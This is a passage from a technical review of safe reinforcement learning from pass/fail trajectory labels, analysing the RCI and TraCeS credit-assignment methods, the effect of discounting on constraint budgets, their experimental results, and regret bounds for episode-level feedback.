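- The state contains the positions of nearby cars, and a step is unsafe when one of them is too close. A model could predict 0 until that happens and then 1, which puts the whole cost on the last step.
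- If all safe episodes run to the full length, a model could predict 1 for any shorter sequence and 0 at full length. This puts the whole cost of a rejected drive on its first step.

Gelo and colleagues plot credits for three drives. The credits rise before the stop, so their LSTM learned neither extreme in those drives, although the labels alone did not rule out either one. Early and colleagues suggest the same reason for the poor rewards they got from successive predictions.

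In these experiments, the original label is already on the step that is truly unsafe. The automated supervisor stops the car when it comes too close to another vehicle, whereas people in the stop model of Poletti and colleagues stop when they expect trouble. Before redistribution, the cost function here is therefore correct up to the stop, and RCI moves part of the cost to earlier steps that were not themselves unsafe. This can make learning easier, because a cost that appears only at the end gives an algorithm little information about earlier decisions, but it makes the step costs less accurate.

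### Where the equivalence breaks down

The theorem concerns undiscounted sums, but Gelo and colleagues use a discount factor in both their CMDP definition and their training formula. With $\gamma=0.99$, a cost of 1 at step 100 has a discounted weight of $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$. If the credits move it to step 0, the weight is 1. If every drive under some policy ends with a stop at step 100, the policy would meet a budget of 0.5 under the original cost but exceed it under the redistributed cost.

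Rearranging the sum shows the effect for any predictions:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\tilde c_t=\gamma^T C+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t h_t .$$

The first term on the right is the original discounted cost. The second term is never negative if the predictions are never negative, so redistribution makes the discounted constraint stricter or leaves it unchanged. Even an accepted drive can have a discounted cost of about 0.43 if it lasts 200 steps and the model predicts 0.5 until the final correction. Some of RCI's improvement in safety could come from this extra strictness rather than from better credit assignment.

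We can avoid the problem by predicting the discounted total and dividing each difference by $\gamma^t$, which cancels the weights. RUDDER instead assumes $\gamma=1$, as does *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026), which redistributes each conversation's outcome over its turns. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) include the discount in the total they redistribute, and warn that discounting the credits again would count it twice.

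Unlike true costs, credits can also be negative. If the predictions are 0.1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, the credits are 0.1, 0.6, −0.4 and 0.7. In an accepted trajectory, the credits must add up to 0, so any positive credit requires a negative one elsewhere, whereas non-negative costs would all be 0. Replacing negative credits with 0 would make each credit a valid cost, but the theorem would no longer hold. The example's credits would then add up to 1.4 instead of 1.

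The third difficulty is that the redistributed cost depends on earlier steps. Gelo and colleagues define it as a function of the current state and action, but they compute it from the whole prefix. Suppose a car can reach the same position by two routes. On one route, the predicted risk jumps from 0.1 to 0.7 at that position, so the credit is 0.6. On the other, the risk was already 0.7, so the credit is 0. The critic, the part of the algorithm that estimates future cost, receives only the current state and action. If both routes are equally common in the data, it learns a credit of 0.3.

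This average gives the right expected total for the policy that produced the data, at least without discounting. But for a new policy that always takes the first route, the average includes only half of the credit at that position. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (2021) derives a similar bias for rewards that arrive as a sum at the end of an interval. If a critic's input is only the last state and action, its estimate also depends on what earlier policies usually did before reaching that state. The original stop cost does not cause this problem in RCI's experiments, because it depends only on the current position of the vehicles or the robot arm.

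### The experiments

Gelo and colleagues tested RCI on two simulated tasks. In HighwayEnv, a car drives through traffic on a multilane highway, and a step is unsafe if the car comes within 0.2 units of another vehicle. In Safe-FetchReach, a seven-joint robot arm must reach a target without entering a spherical hazard region. For each task, they generated 5,000 episodes with policies trained only for reward. For the main highway comparison, they mixed such episodes with episodes of random actions.

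They compared RCI with three alternatives that use the same policy-learning algorithm. One ignores safety, and another uses the original cost at the stop. The third, Hazard, adds the predicted probability that a given state and action occur in an unsafe trajectory to the predicted probability that such a trajectory ends there.

RCI had fewer violations than all three, a reduction that Gelo and colleagues summarise as roughly fivefold across the two tasks. Its return on the highway was not significantly different from that of the policy that ignores safety ($p=0.35$), but with only five runs per method, the test could have missed a substantial loss of return. RCI remained safer when the highway data came only from reward-trained policies or only from random actions, so its advantage did not depend on skilled driving in the data.

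How Gelo and colleagues selected policies makes the size of the improvement less certain. For each method, they trained three policies at each of five budgets and evaluated the one with the fewest violations over 1,000 new episodes, using the simulator's true safety labels. An engineer with only recorded data cannot select a policy this way, because it requires running the candidates and knowing when they are unsafe. The budgets are also hard to interpret. They are percentiles of the total cost in the data, but every undiscounted total is 0 or 1, so each percentile must also be 0 or 1. A budget of 1 would allow every policy, and intermediate budgets would require some other measure of cost, such as a discounted one.

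Two further highway experiments added errors to the labels, with three runs per method. One moved each stop by up to 15 steps in either direction, and the other reversed the labels of a random 20% of trajectories. RCI's violation rate rose less than those of the original stop cost and Hazard, which Gelo and colleagues attribute to the smoothing effect of decomposition. This is plausible for the moved stops, because the total remains 1 wherever the stop is. A reversed label changes the total, and the correction then forces the credits to add up to the wrong number, so any resistance to such errors must come from the way the LSTM spreads the cost or from the policy learner.

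### Association and cause

Gelo and colleagues also plotted the critics' estimates of future cost on a map of the road. With the original labels, almost all the estimated cost is at the point of violation. With RCI, it rises gradually as the car approaches traffic, and they conclude that redistribution recovers "meaningful temporal causality". But a good critic trained on the true costs would also give higher estimates on the approach, because it predicts future cost. The map is evidence that redistribution helped the critic learn, but not that the earlier steps have the costs that RCI assigned to them.

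They are more cautious in their list of limitations, where they write that the method captures "statistical, not causal, associations" and identifies risky situations, not actions that cause harm. The mechanism supports this reading, since a step gets credit when it helps to predict the label. In the earlier example, hard braking for a child whom the sensors do not record would get credit this way.

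The RUDDER paper uses "causal" in a narrower sense, in which a redistribution is causal if each credit depends only on the trajectory up to that step. The credits for that braking would meet this definition. Finding out whether the braking itself causes harm would require changing the braking while keeping the child in the same place.

Li and colleagues compared several credit assignment methods, including RUDDER, on a simulated task with two branches. The last action determines the reward on one branch, and a coin toss determines it on the other. On the coin-toss branch, a perfect predictor would predict 0.5 until the toss. If the correction is added to the last step, as in RCI, that step gets a credit of 0.5 or −0.5, although the action had no effect. Of the methods compared, only Li and colleagues' own method and the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's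 average, gave the last action on the coin-toss branch a credit of zero.

Their method reruns a trajectory with some actions replaced, reuses the original random events wherever the state and action are unchanged, and averages the effect of each action over many combinations of replacements. Even these credits depend on which policy supplies the replacement actions. In a task where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, random replacements give nearly every step similar credit, while replacements from a policy that can already navigate give almost no credit to the steps after the door.

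## Violation credits: factoring the probability that no violation has occurred

RCI derives its credits from forecasts of how a trajectory will end. TraCeS (Low and colleagues) instead estimates, after each step, the probability that the trajectory has not yet broken the limit. Each fall in that probability becomes a cost for the step where it occurs. The method needs only pass/fail labels, not the true per-step costs or the budget.

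### Scores that can only fall

The method assumes that violations are irreversible: once the supervisor has rejected a prefix, they must also reject every longer prefix of the same trajectory. Low and colleagues give the examples of entering a forbidden region, crashing and exceeding a cumulative budget. The budget example meets this condition if costs are non-negative. A limit on a car's average speed would not qualify, because a car that has gone too fast can slow down and bring the average back under the limit.

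Number the steps from 1 to $T$, and let $p_t$ be the estimated probability that no violation has occurred by the end of step $t$, with $p_0=1$. The violation credit of a step is the ratio of two successive estimates:

$$q_t=\frac{p_t}{p_{t-1}},\qquad\qquad p_T=q_1q_2\cdots q_T .$$

All the intermediate estimates cancel in the product. Since $p_t$ never rises, every factor lies between 0 and 1. A factor of 1 means that the step left the estimate unchanged, and a factor of 0.5 means that it halved the estimate. To get a cost that adds up over the steps, TraCeS takes minus the logarithm of each factor:

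$$\tilde C_t=-\log q_t,\qquad\qquad \sum_t\tilde C_t=-\log p_T .$$

The table applies this to the pothole drive, which has a budget of 5. The estimates in the third row are invented, but they fall as expected from a reasonable model that has learned the budget only approximately.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
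| Estimate $p_t$ | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Factor $q_t$ | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Surrogate cost $\tilde C_t$ | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 0 |

The surrogate costs add up to 2.41, which is $-\log 0.09$. They rank the three costly steps in the opposite order to the true costs. Crossing into the oncoming lane used most of the budget but left the drive acceptable, while the return had a small true cost but took the total over the limit.

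### The estimator and its training

The product form comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024). Low and Kumar trained a recurrent network to output the probability that each step is safe, then multiplied these probabilities, assuming that the steps' outcomes are independent given the network's summary of the past. TraCeS does not need that assumption because it defines each factor as a ratio, so the product holds automatically. Low and Kumar also tried a policy that saw only the current state and found that it could not fully comply with a constraint that depended on the history.

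The network in TraCeS is a GRU (gated recurrent unit), which carries a memory from step to step like the LSTM in RUDDER. In the published settings it is tiny, with two layers and a memory of size 4. A second network compares the memory before and after each step and outputs two numbers, $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$, which define a distribution for the surrogate cost:

$$\tilde C_t=e^{\mu_t+\sigma_t\epsilon_t},\qquad \epsilon_t\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

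The exponential keeps the surrogate cost positive, so the estimate can never rise. The policy and the critic for the surrogate cost receive the GRU's memory along with the current state, so they can treat a car that has nearly exhausted its budget differently from a car in the same position that has used none of it. RCI's critic could not do this.

Low and colleagues train the estimator with cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes/no predictions. If $S$ is the sum of the surrogate costs over a labelled prefix, the loss is

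$$S\ \text{ for an accepted prefix},\qquad\qquad -\log\big(1-e^{-S}\big)\ \text{ for a rejected one}.$$

Chirra and colleagues tried a loss of this form first but abandoned it because the gradients were unstable, even though their factors depended only on the current state and action. An accepted label lowers the surrogate cost of every step in the prefix with a gradient of magnitude 1, and a rejected label raises them all with a gradient of magnitude $1/(e^S-1)$. Since a single label treats every step in the prefix equally, the estimator locates violations by comparing labels. If the supervisor accepts a drive at step 20 and rejects it at step 40, the acceptance keeps the costs of the first 20 steps low, so the later steps must account for the rejection.

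The upward force falls from 0.58 when $S=1$ to less than 0.001 when $S=7$, as the estimator becomes confident that a violation has occurred. Once it has detected a violation, the labels barely raise the surrogate costs of any unsafe steps that follow. To keep long products numerically stable, Low and colleagues also cap each step's surrogate cost at 7, which corresponds to a factor of about 0.0009.

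### Selecting trajectories to label

Policy learning and estimator training take turns. The current policy generates trajectories, and the program ranks them by their coefficient of variation, a measure of relative uncertainty:

$$\mathrm{CV}=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t\mathrm{Var}[\tilde C_t]}}{\sum_t\mathbb E[\tilde C_t]} .$$

The supervisor labels the trajectories with the highest values. Once at least 20 new trajectories have been selected for labelling, the estimator retrains on them together with older ones so that it does not forget its earlier training. PPO-Lagrangian, the standard constrained algorithm from the RLSF comparison, then improves the policy using the surrogate cost in place of the true one. In two timing tests, this added a little over 4% to the running time.

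The CV is a debatable measure of how useful a label would be. Suppose one trajectory has an expected surrogate cost of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and another has an expected cost of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The estimated probability that the supervisor would accept the trajectory is close to 1 for the first and about 0.5 for the second. Yet the first has a CV of 2, and the second has a CV of only 0.43.

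With 1,000 labelled trajectories per run, selection by CV still helped in the two of twelve tasks where random selection exceeded the average cost limit of 25. It lowered the average cost from 31.1 to 18.0 in Hopper and from 30.8 to 24.3 in BallRun. In the other ten tasks, both kinds of selection stayed within the limit, and neither was consistently safer.

### Turning the estimate into a budget

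Low and colleagues want the supervisor to accept at least a share $d$ of the policy's trajectories. Since they cannot ask the supervisor about every trajectory, they use the estimate instead and require $\mathbb E[p_T]\ge d$. Standard constrained algorithms need an expected sum of step costs, but $p_T$ is a product. Jensen's inequality provides the link. Because the logarithm is concave, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

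$$\log\mathbb E[p_T]\ \ge\ \mathbb E[\log p_T]=-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\tilde C_t\Big].$$

It is therefore enough to require

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\tilde C_t\Big]\le-\log d .$$

This is the usual CMDP constraint, with the surrogate cost as the cost and $-\log d$ as the budget (0.105 for $d=0.9$). This constraint is stricter than the original, because every policy that satisfies it has an average estimate of at least 0.9, but some policies with an average of 0.9 fail it. Whether the supervisor would accept 90% of the trajectories depends on the accuracy of the estimator.

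Low and colleagues also bound how much strictness the step adds. If $p_T$ is never below some $\varepsilon>0$, then

$$\log\mathbb E[p_T]-\mathbb E[\log p_T]\le\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_T)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

They expect the gap to shrink during training, because the estimates for different trajectories of the same policy become more alike.

### What a perfect estimator would return

Each step in the benchmark tasks has a cost of 0 or 1, and the budget is 25. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the suite that supplies most of the tasks, assigns a cost of 1 to every step in which a running robot exceeds the speed limit. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) uses the same budget for the speed-limit tasks and traces it to a recommendation from 2020.

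Suppose a robot exceeds the speed limit on 40 steps of an episode. A perfect estimator correctly indicates after every step whether the running total of these steps is still at most 25.

| Unsafe step | True cost | Estimate afterwards | Factor | Surrogate cost, capped at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 25th | 1 each | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 26th | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 27th to 40th | 1 each | 0 | 0/0, undefined | Any value fits |

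The entire determinate credit falls on the 26th unsafe step, even though the robot may have run at exactly the same speed on the other 39. If it had started speeding earlier in the episode, the credit would have moved to an earlier step. (Low and colleagues describe the labelling rule once as accepting totals up to 25 and once as accepting only totals below 25. Under the stricter rule, the credit falls on the 25th unsafe step.)

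More labels or a larger network would not bring the credits closer to the true costs, because a perfect estimator would return these same credits. The credit marks the step that exceeds the budget, while the true cost measures how much of the budget each step uses. The two would agree on the first unsafe step if the budget were 0. With a budget of 25, a policy trained on perfect credits can take 25 unsafe steps in every episode without incurring any surrogate cost.

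The learned credits partly match this picture. In the sample episodes that Low and colleagues plot, the surrogate cost typically peaks where the running total reaches the limit of 25 and stays close to zero over steps with no true cost. It also has smaller spikes at other unsafe steps, which make the credits look more like the true costs, although a perfect estimator would not produce them. Uncertainty about the running total could explain these spikes. The estimates are high for totals below about 15 and drop rapidly as totals cross 25, with the widest spread near the limit. If the estimate starts to drop before the limit, each unsafe step on the way gets part of the drop, as the crossing does in the pothole table.

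Low and colleagues use two ratios to summarise where the credits fall. The first divides the average surrogate cost in stretches without true cost by the average over the whole trajectory, and it is well below 1. The second divides the average surrogate cost in five-step windows around the crossing by the same whole-trajectory average. It is mostly well above 1 and usually highest in the five steps just after the crossing. They attribute this delay to the sparse labels.

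Both results would also hold for the true costs. An episode of 1,000 steps might have 50 unsafe steps in a few long bursts, with the crossing in the middle of a burst.

| Step costs | Ratio in stretches without true cost | Ratio in a five-step window at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every step | 1 | 1 |
| True costs | 0 | 20 |
| Perfect violation credits | 0 | 200 |

The ratios thus rule out an even spread, but an estimator that had learned the true costs and one that only detected the crossing could both produce values well below 1 and well above 1. A better test would compare unsafe steps with one another. The 5th and 26th unsafe steps have the same true cost, so the peak at the crossing is evidence that the estimator has learned something other than the true costs. This fits Low and colleagues' description of the credits as "control-relevant safety surrogates".

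### How strict the surrogate budget is

With perfect credits and the cap at 7, an episode that exceeds the budget has a surrogate cost of at least 7, and every other episode has a surrogate cost of 0. The surrogate budget of 0.105 therefore lets the policy exceed the budget in at most $0.105/7\approx1.5\%$ of episodes, while the original requirement with $d=0.9$ would allow 10%. At a violation rate of 10%, the average estimate is 0.9, as required, but the average surrogate cost is at least 0.7, nearly seven times the surrogate budget.

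The theorem on the gap does not help predict this. At a violation rate of 10%, the two sides of Jensen's inequality differ by 0.59, but with $\varepsilon=e^{-7}$ the bound allows a difference of about 54,000. Since the cap applies to each step and not to the whole trajectory, $p_T$ can be even smaller, and the bound even larger.

In this idealised case, the cap determines how heavily a violation counts toward the constraint. Raising it from 7 to 10 would lower the permitted rate to 1.05%. When Low and colleagues made that change in four tasks, costs and rewards changed only modestly and in no consistent direction. This may be because the learned estimates fall over several steps, so that few steps reach the cap.

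They also varied $d$, with 1,000 labelled trajectories per run. The table compares the average true costs of their policies with the violation rates that perfect credits would permit.

| $d$ | Surrogate budget | Permitted violations, perfect credits | Ant | Hopper | AntRun | CarRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.14% | 20.4 | 18.0 | 19.6 | 20.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 1.5% | 16.3 | 18.0 | 23.0 | 21.4 |
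| 0.8 | 0.223 | 3.2% | 20.5 | 26.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 9.9% | 27.3 | 49.1 | 30.5 | 41.0 |

The setting works in the expected direction at the lower end, but it is not a calibrated acceptance rate. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.9 makes the surrogate budget ten times larger, yet Hopper's cost did not change and Ant's fell. At $d=0.5$, AntRun had an average cost of 30.5. If only a tenth of its episodes had exceeded the limit, each would have needed about 80 unsafe steps out of 200. Violations were probably more common than perfect credits would permit.

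Discounting makes the constraint less strict. Low and colleagues multiply each surrogate cost in the constraint by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma=0.99$. This shrinks the sum, so a policy can satisfy the discounted constraint without satisfying the undiscounted one, and the guarantee from Jensen's inequality no longer applies. A violation 200 steps into an episode would count as 0.94 instead of 7, which raises the permitted rate to about 11%. After about 420 steps, a violation would count for less than the whole surrogate budget, so a policy could exceed the true budget in every episode. Average costs in the main experiments stayed below 25, so the policies did not do this.

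### Results on twelve tasks

The main experiments use four speed-limit tasks with simulated runners (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d), the four Circle tasks, and four Run tasks in which a robot must race down an avenue without crossing its edges. A script computes the labels from the simulator's true cost. The table gives the average true cost per episode over eight training runs, each with 100 test episodes. The limit is 25 throughout. RLSF receives this limit but not the costs. The available version of RLSF does not support the Run tasks.

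| Task | Costs and budget known (PPO-Lagrangian) | RLSF | Cost-and-threshold baseline | TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 21.5 | 1.6 | 25.3 | 16.2 |
| PointCircle2 | 29.1 | 2.6 | 22.7 | 19.8 |
| CarCircle1 | 23.5 | 33.8 | 28.2 | 11.3 |
| CarCircle2 | 28.3 | 20.2 | 44.0 | 11.9 |
| Ant | 14.4 | 5.8 | 20.3 | 19.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 2.1 | 0.5 | 99.7 | 22.4 |
| Hopper | 29.1 | 20.4 | 284.2 | 17.1 |
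| Walker2d | 10.3 | 0.3 | 16.7 | 24.1 |
| AntRun | 25.4 | – | 33.3 | 21.4 |
| BallRun | 17.8 | – | 35.3 | 24.7 |
| CarRun | 22.0 | – | 13.3 | 23.3 |
| DroneRun | 33.2 | – | 18.1 | 13.6 |

TraCeS is the only method whose average cost is within the limit in every task. The algorithm given the true costs exceeds the limit in five tasks, but its goal is looser. It is trained to keep the average cost at or below 25, whereas TraCeS is trained to produce individual episodes that the supervisor will accept, and the surrogate constraint makes TraCeS more conservative still.

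The averages do not show whether TraCeS reaches its goal of a 90% acceptance rate. If nine episodes in ten cost 26 and the tenth cost 0, the average would be only 23.4, but the supervisor would reject 90% of the episodes. For Walker2d, the published average over eight runs is 24.1, with a standard deviation of 3.9. If no run had averaged more than the limit of 25, the standard deviation could not have exceeded about 2.5, so at least one run must have averaged above the limit.

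It is unclear why TraCeS did so much better than the cost-and-threshold baseline. The baseline can't represent dependence on earlier steps, but that should not matter here, because the true cost in these tasks depends only on the current state and action. The shift ambiguity, combined with discounting, is a plausible cause. The two methods also differ in their networks and in how they select trajectories, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of factoring the probability. The difference was even larger with only 1,000 labelled trajectories per run, where TraCeS stayed below 25 in all twelve tasks and the baseline did so in two.

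RLSF's costs are usually far below the limit, as expected from a method that tends to mark safe steps as unsafe. TraCeS earned more reward in six of the eight tasks both could run. In HalfCheetah and Walker2d, RLSF earned more reward at almost no cost, with 2,798 against 2,211 in Walker2d. It used more labels there, 15,227 trajectories against 5,735. In each of the two PointCircle tasks, TraCeS was also tested with 3,000 labelled trajectories, slightly fewer than RLSF used. It earned 40.6 and 39.9, against RLSF's 41.9 and 39.9, and had higher costs.

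A test with a budget of 50 gives some of the best evidence that the estimator finds the supervisor's limit. With 5,000 labelled trajectories, TraCeS had average costs of 38.9 in Ant, 47.9 in Hopper, 43.9 in AntRun and 49.9 in CarRun. The test raised only the total cost that the supervisor would tolerate, leaving the speed limits and the cost of a step unchanged. The policies used most of the additional allowance, as one would expect if the credits mark when the budget runs out.

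Low and colleagues list early violations among the limitations, since the method works towards eventual compliance and the first policies can be unsafe before the estimator settles. In their experiments, the estimator first trains on labelled recordings from *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a collection with many combinations of reward and cost. Low and colleagues recommend this pretraining in their published code for reproducing their results. Their counts of labelled trajectories include only those used for retraining, not these recordings. Without pretraining, the average costs in four tasks still stayed below 25, but rewards fell, from 2,373 to 1,934 in HalfCheetah.

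### How much feedback a labelled trajectory contains

A labelled trajectory in these experiments carries much more than one bit. In the speed-limit tasks, the script labels the prefix after every 20 steps, so a full episode of 1,000 steps has 50 labels. The 2,749 labelled trajectories for HalfCheetah therefore contain up to about 137,000 labels. The labels within a trajectory are not independent, because once a prefix is rejected, all later ones are too. A person could give the same information by naming the first checkpoint where the run is unacceptable, which has 51 possible answers (one of the 50 checkpoints, or none). That is less work than making 50 separate judgements, but the person must still keep track of the whole episode.

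Low and colleagues tested wider gaps between checkpoints with 1,000 labelled trajectories per run. The table shows the average costs.

| Task | Label every 20 steps | Every 40 steps | Every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 14.3 | 14.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 21.3 | 28.3 | 22.6 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 24.5 | 26.3 |
| Walker2d | 22.6 | 29.6 | 28.0 |

Ant became slightly safer and its reward rose, but Walker2d became less safe and its reward fell from 1,657 to 1,380. Low and colleagues suggest that good Walker2d policies run close to the speed limit, where small errors in the credits change the policy noticeably. They also point out that fewer checkpoints leave the estimator with fewer comparisons between an accepted prefix and a slightly longer rejected one.

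With a single label at the end of each episode, the estimator must locate violations by comparing episodes. As with RCI, the labels alone permit very uninformative credits, such as putting the whole cost of every rejected episode on its last step. Low and colleagues tested this feedback on four tasks, with 5,000 labelled trajectories in each. Average costs were 16.6 in Ant and 6.2 in CarRun, but 26.6 in AntRun and 50.8 in HalfCheetah, where the standard deviation across runs was 51.6. Whole-episode labels can be enough to train an acceptable policy in some tasks, but the evidence is much weaker than the main results might suggest.

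### Mistaken labels and human supervisors

Low and colleagues imitated an unreliable supervisor by reversing each label with a fixed probability, both during and after pretraining. They conclude that the method is robust up to an error rate of 10%, with costs near or below the limit. Most of the figures support this, but Hopper's average cost was 33.9 with 5% of labels reversed, 27.3 with 10% and 49.0 with 20%. In AntRun, the cost stayed close to the limit even at 20%, but the reward fell from 494 to 310.

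They attribute the caution to the Jensen gap, which widens when estimates vary more. The noise can also penalise harmless behaviour directly. If the supervisor wrongly rejects 10% of harmless prefixes, the best estimate for a harmless prefix is 0.9. A completely safe policy then has a surrogate cost of $-\log0.9=0.105$, which uses up the entire surrogate budget for $d=0.9$. With 20% of labels reversed, its surrogate cost is 0.223, so no policy can meet the constraint. Noise can also weaken the penalty for exceeding the true budget. At an error rate of 10%, the estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when the true cost crosses the budget, which adds 2.2 to the surrogate cost instead of 7.

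The only test with human labels used a simpler requirement than keeping within a budget. HalfCheetah had to stay upright for 150 steps, and an annotator rejected any episode in which it fell. Low and colleagues switched off the task reward, so the policy learned only from this feedback. Each method had three runs, with 100 labelled trajectories per run. The annotator then judged 10 new episodes from each run without knowing which method had produced them.

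| Method | Episodes without a fall | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| TraCeS | 66.7% | 17.0 |
| RLSF | 50.0% | 8.2 |
| Cost-and-threshold baseline | 33.3% | 26.2 |

These percentages correspond to 20, 15 and 10 episodes out of 30. The difference of five episodes between TraCeS and RLSF could easily be due to chance. A fall is a single visible event, so the labels follow the any-unsafe rule. The annotator did not have to weigh several small lapses against a tolerance that might change. Low and colleagues acknowledge that a supervisor who becomes stricter during training may require more calibration. The test with a budget of 50 doesn't cover that case, because the limit stayed fixed within each run.

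## How much a policy learner needs to know about the costs

In their theorem on redistributed costs, Gelo and colleagues proved that, without discounting, a learner that predicts every trajectory's total cost correctly also predicts every policy's expected cost correctly, however it divides the totals among the steps. With limited data, a learner predicts the totals only approximately, and only for trajectories like those it has seen. How much these errors matter depends on how the new policy differs from the one that produced the data.

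### From errors in totals to errors in a policy's cost

Let $\hat C$ be the learned cost, $g=\hat C-C$ its error at a single step, and $G(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}g(s_t,a_t)$ its error in the total of a trajectory with $H$ steps. Without discounting, the learner misjudges the expected cost of a policy $\pi$ by

$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\hat C(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t C(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\mathbb E_\pi[G(\tau)].$$

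The step errors can be large as long as they cancel within each trajectory.

The learner can check $G$ only on its data, which came from some other policy $\mu$. We can transfer the result to $\pi$ by weighting each trajectory by how much more often $\pi$ produces it than $\mu$ does. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\big(\mathbb E_\pi[G]\big)^2\le\max_\tau\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_\mu(\tau)}\;\mathbb E_\mu[G^2].$$

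This bound is often useless. If $\mu$ chooses at random between two actions at each of 20 steps, a policy that fixes its action at every step can make one trajectory $2^{20}$ (about a million) times as likely as it is under $\mu$. With a root-mean-square error of 0.1 in the totals, the bound would then allow an error of 102 in the policy's expected cost.

A much better bound holds because $G$ is a sum of step errors. Let $M$ be the coverage ratio, the largest factor by which $\pi$ takes any action in any state at any step number more often than $\mu$ does. Ren and Xie use the inequality

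$$\big(\mathbb E_\pi[G]\big)^2\le H\,M\;\mathbb E_\mu[G^2].$$

In the example $M=2$, so the error in the policy's expected cost is at most $\sqrt{40}\times0.1\approx0.63$.

The proof takes a few lines if the start state is fixed. Let $Q_t(s,a)$ be the expected sum of the errors from step $t$ onwards if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\mu$, and let $V_t(s)$ be its average over the actions that $\mu$ chooses. Put $A_1=Q_1$ and $A_t=Q_t-V_t$ for later steps. Then

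$$G=\sum_{t=1}^{H}A_t(s_t,a_t)+\sum_{t=1}^{H-1}\xi_t,\qquad \xi_t=V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})-\mathbb E[V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t].$$

The terms $\xi_t$ come only from random transitions and average zero under every policy, so $\mathbb E_\pi[G]=\sum_t\mathbb E_\pi[A_t]$. Under $\mu$, all the terms are uncorrelated, so $\mathbb E_\mu[G^2]\ge\sum_t\mathbb E_\mu[A_t^2]$. It follows that

$$\big(\mathbb E_\pi[G]\big)^2\le H\sum_t\mathbb E_\pi[A_t^2]\le HM\sum_t\mathbb E_\mu[A_t^2]\le HM\;\mathbb E_\mu[G^2].$$

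Converting $g$ to $A_t$ is potential shaping with $V$ as the potential, which removes the part of the per-step errors that only moves cost between steps.

If the new policy does something that is not in the data, $M$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Suppose every recorded drive is the pothole drive, in which crossing, passing and returning cost 3, 2 and 1. A learner could assign all 6 units to the return and still match every recorded total. If a new policy spends one more step in the oncoming lane, its true total is $3+2+2+1=8$ but its learned total is still 6, so the learner would accept it under a budget of 7.

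If the learned cost of every candidate policy is within $\varepsilon$ of its true cost, the learner can allow for the error by lowering the budget from $b$ to $b-\varepsilon$. Every policy it then accepts has a true cost of at most $b$, and every policy with a true cost of at most $b-2\varepsilon$ remains available.

### Learning by trial and error

Most of the theory is about maximising reward without a safety constraint, but step costs can be estimated in the same way as step rewards. The usual measure of performance is regret, the total over all episodes of the gap between the best policy's expected reward and the agent's. If regret over $K$ episodes grows in proportion to $\sqrt K$, the average gap per episode shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$.

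*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) studies an agent that sees its states and actions but receives only the sum of each episode's rewards, when the episode ends. Each reward lies between 0 and 1 and varies randomly around a mean that depends on the state and action. For $S$ states and $A$ actions, the paper gives the following bounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

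| Feedback | Transition probabilities | Regret | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at every step | Unknown | $H\sqrt{SAK}$, the best possible | Tractable |
| Episode total | Known | $SAH\sqrt K$ | Generally intractable |
| Episode total | Known | $(SA)^{3/2}H\sqrt K$ | Tractable |
| Episode total | Unknown | $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt K$, if $SA\ge H$ | Tractable |

For 100 states, 4 actions and 50 steps, the last bound is about 28,000 times the first. Efroni and colleagues leave open how much of this gap better algorithms could remove.

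Their learner fits step rewards to the totals by least squares, with a penalty on large values. This is the count-matrix problem from the section on total costs, and the penalty again produces one answer even when many would fit. Here that does no harm, because the guarantee concerns the weighted error

$$(\hat r-r)^\top\Big(\lambda I+\sum_k d_kd_k^\top\Big)(\hat r-r),$$

where $d_k$ holds the step counts of episode $k$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The estimate is accurate for combinations of steps that the agent has often tried, and may be poor for others. The agent therefore explores policies whose expected counts differ from those of past episodes. If no policy can produce the combination that would separate two reward functions, the agent never learns which one is right and never needs to.

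Such exploration is a drawback when the unknown quantity is a cost. An optimistic agent assumes that poorly known steps have low costs until it has tried them, so it can learn about dangerous steps by taking them. A bound on regret limits the lost reward but not the harm done.

Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, reduce the feedback to one bit. The probability that an episode counts as a success is

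$$P(y=1\mid\tau)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w^\top\phi(\tau)}},$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ is a known list of $d$ features with length at most 1, and $w$ is an unknown list of weights with length at most $B$. The agent tries to maximise its expected number of successes. With high probability, its regret is at most of order

$$\Big[H\sqrt{(H+S)SA}+H^2+\sqrt{Fd}\,\big(d^3+B^{3/2}\big)\Big]\sqrt K,$$

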